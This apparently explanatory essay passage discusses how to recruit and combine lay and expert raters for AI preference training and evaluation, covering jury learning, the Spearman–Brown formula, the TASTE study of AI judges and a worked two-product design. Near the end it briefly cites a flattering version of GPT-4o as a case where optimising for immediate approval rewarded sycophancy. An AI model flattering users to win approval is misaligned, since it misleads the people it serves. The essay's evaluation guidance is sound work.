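A developer who wants to use both groups' tastes can model them separately and combine the predictions by a stated rule. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) do this in *Jury Learning* by modelling every rater. They trained their system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for offensiveness by five people from a pool of 17,280. To predict how any of these people would rate a new comment, the system combines the comment's text with the person's past ratings and the groups they belong to.

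The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example four experts and eight lay people. The system draws people at random to match, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median jury's verdict, along with how often the juries disagreed. It can also find the smallest change to the make-up that would reverse the verdict. In the earlier example of pooled labels, the preferred passage changed once experts supplied more than about 15.5% of the labels, so a jury of twelve would favour the AI passage with one expert and the human passage with two.

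Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. These juries had a far larger share of non-white and non-binary people than the original pool, and the classification changed for 14% of comments. Some of that change may have come from the new model, which predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for the usual kind of model. The method only works on a dataset that records who the raters are, and the dataset must include enough experts if a developer wants expert jurors.

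She also has to choose how to combine the predictions. Suppose lay people and experts score three stories relative to a reference story, which both groups set at 0.

| Story | Lay score | Expert score | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.65 | −0.2 |

Lay people alone would choose A, the average favours C, and the lower of the two groups' scores favours B. The groups' scores can be compared to find the lower one only because both groups used the same reference story, since the Bradley–Terry model doesn't set a zero point. The average usually gives more weight to the steadier group, because its scores are further apart. If the developer wants the groups to have equal influence, she should first rescale their scores to the same spread.

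*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a loosely related method that predicts how reliable each of several AI judges will be on a particular item and uses those predictions to pick a panel. The panels matched human experts' verdicts more closely than single judges or fixed panels did. But the method is designed to match those verdicts, so it can't help a developer who hasn't decided whether experts should set the standard.

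Instead of combining groups, a developer can predict what each user will like. The nearest-neighbour method that Analytis and colleagues used for wine does this by finding people with similar ratings, but it can't score a story that nobody has rated. That requires a model that also uses the text, as jury learning does. An individual model lets two readers want different things without treating either as wrong. However, it needs ratings from each user, and it may keep giving people what they already like. It also needs a separate check for defects, because a model trained on the ratings of a reader who overlooks contradictions won't mark stories down for them.

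### How many raters to recruit

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a panel's average score, which is how strongly we would expect it to correlate with the average from another panel of the same size, drawn from the same group:

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of n raters' scores has a reliability of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between two raters. In the Bordeaux ratings that Analytis and colleagues studied, r was 0.60 for critics and 0.27 for amateurs. The average of three critics' scores (1.8/2.2, or 0.82) is therefore about as reliable as the average of twelve amateurs' scores (3.24/3.97, or 0.82).

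| Minimum reliability | Critics needed | Amateurs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 52 |

One critic's rating steadies an average about as much as four amateurs' ratings do, so critics are cheaper to use if they charge less than four times as much.

But each group's average reliably measures only that group's taste. The wine figures implied that the critics' shared taste and the amateurs' shared taste correlate at about 0.9. The average of three critics should then correlate at about 0.81 with the amateurs' shared taste, which the average of five amateurs could match. Even an unlimited number of critics would reach only about 0.9, which eleven amateurs could match. A developer who wants to know what amateurs like should therefore recruit a dozen amateurs if she can, however good her critics are.

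She should run a small pilot to find the correlations for her own product, because readers may disagree about stories more than tasters do about wine. In the writing study that compared human and AI passages, agreement about quality among lay judges was no higher than 0.22. If readers' scores correlate at 0.15, she will need about 25 readers to reach a reliability of 0.82. The formula also applies only if raters work separately, so the scores of twelve people who discuss each story first may be no more reliable than those of a much smaller group working separately.

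These numbers matter most for the test set, where each verdict must be reliable. For training, the developer may do better collecting a single label for each of many pairs, because a reward model can average over similar passages.

### When experts disagree with one another

Experts may apply different standards. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web addresses they assessed. If experts disagree this often, a model's failure to match one of them may be only weak evidence that the model is poor.

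Disagreement among experts also limits what we can learn from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic evaluation of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Such proposals have no answer key, so the models had to predict which of two proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months' and four years' experience took part. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

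Before the discussions, researchers agreed with a preference expressed by someone in the other pair only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement rose only for preferences held with strong confidence, from 59% of 70 comparisons to 68% of 58. With so few comparisons, the rise could be due to luck.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held preferences in which a researcher's two scores differed by at least 2 points. This left 166 pairs. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs so that a few proposals wouldn't dominate, which reduced the number to 92. Other researchers agreed with the label 77% of the time on the 85 pairs where the comparison was possible.

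The 19 AI models scored between 41% and 60%, with an average of 52%. Their scores vary about as much as we would expect if all 19 were guessing. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, improved from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, which suggests it wasn't only guessing. But the best of 19 guessers would reach 60% about half the time, so Fable 5's score alone is weak evidence of judgement.

That 60% should be compared with the highest score a model could realistically get, which is below 100% because the researchers disagree with one another. Suppose they share an underlying verdict on each pair, and each independently matches it with the same probability. To agree with one another 77% of the time, each must match it about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A model that always gave the shared verdict would therefore score about 87%. On the unfiltered preferences, where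 researchers agreed 53% of the time, it would score only about 62%, so a score of 60% would be close to the maximum.

The researchers' lead over Fable 5 is also uncertain. Without the four proposals that appear in ten pairs each, 52 pairs remain, on which the researchers agree about 70% of the time and Fable 5 scores 62%. A gap of 8 points on so few pairs could easily be luck. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels (38 and 27), so a model could lose many points just by failing to predict those two people's peculiarities.

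Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements from the discussions by their main cause. About 37% arose because a researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or because the text or the task was unclear. A developer can reduce these with clearer text and better briefing. Another 23% were about predictions that later experiments might settle, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, the researchers weighted importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Better briefing won't remove those disagreements unless the developer chooses the weights herself.

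The AI models also had trouble following instructions. They received the same guidelines as the researchers, which said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but they often focused on it anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five models rose by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Hiding what a judge should ignore may work better than asking the judge to ignore it, as with the label on a wine bottle.

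Giving the models earlier scores and comments from the researchers had mixed results. The models often relied on crude patterns, such as which techniques a researcher favoured. A developer who builds a model of each user's taste should test it on works unlike those the user has already rated. Otherwise, she may think the model captures the user's taste when it only reflects their favourite subjects.

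### A decision for two products

Suppose a company is planning two products. One writes short stories for people to read on the train, and the other suggests revisions to fiction editors. The same trained writers and members of the public are available to rate both.

| | Casual story writer | Editor's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What a rating reports | Which story the rater would rather finish | Which revision the rater would send to the author |
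| Who is affected | People who use the app | Editors, then authors and their readers |
| Errors lay raters may miss | Contradictions between distant scenes, copied passages | Changes to the author's meaning or voice |
| Expert preferences users may not share | Dislike of familiar phrases | One publisher's conventions |
| Design | Lay liking with an expert veto | Experts only, then a model for each editor |
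| Raters for each test item | 12 to 25 readers | 3 editors |
| Group left out of the preference ratings | Trained writers | Ordinary readers |

For the story-writing model, the company starts with the trial. Suppose the experts mark 12 contradictions and 18 clichés. Most readers want 11 of the contradictions fixed but object to only 3 of the clichés, and they object to about as many harmless passages. The veto should then cover contradictions but not clichés. Readers alone judge which of the remaining stories are more enjoyable. Using only expert ratings would probably have taught the model to avoid clichés that its readers don't mind.

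The editor's assistant needs a different design because its users are editors. A reader may prefer a smoother version of a paragraph without knowing that the author made the narrator awkward on purpose. The company should recruit editors from several publishers, record which editor supplied each label, and show each editor some of the same pairs again after a few weeks. If the editors disagree with one another but make the same choices the second time, the company has reason to build a model for each of them. If they often reverse themselves, it should average several editors' choices, since a model of one editor would mostly fit noise.

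The panel sizes are based on the wine correlations until the company has its own, and the higher figure for readers allows for less agreement about stories. With 500 test pairs, three editors would make 1,500 judgements and twelve readers 6,000. The two panels would cost the same if an editor charged four times as much per judgement as a reader, so cost wouldn't be a good reason to use editors for the app or readers for the assistant.

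### Checks after training

Training can produce faults that weren't in the stories people rated, and a model that checks for defects may not recognise them. The company should therefore ask new raters to compare the trained model's output with the old model's, without telling them which is which. These raters should include the group whose preferences the company left out. For the casual story writer, trained writers would choose the better-written stories and mark contradictions. For the assistant, ordinary readers would compare the revised passages with the originals. With 200 independent judgements from each group, each percentage would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

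The company should report the results separately for each group. If 100 readers prefer the new story model 60% of the time, 25 trained writers prefer it 30% of the time, and everyone judges the same number of pairs, the pooled figure is 54%. That looks like a small improvement, even though the trained writers preferred the old model by more than two to one. The company should also ask readers again after they have used the app for a month, because relying on immediate approval can reward habits that people later tire of, as may have happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

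The company can reasonably release the new story model despite a lower rating from the trained writers if they find the stories too conventional but mark no more contradictions than before, and readers still enjoy the stories a month later. It shouldn't then advertise the stories as better written. If the writers mark more contradictions than before, the model fails the veto and the company should fix it before release.
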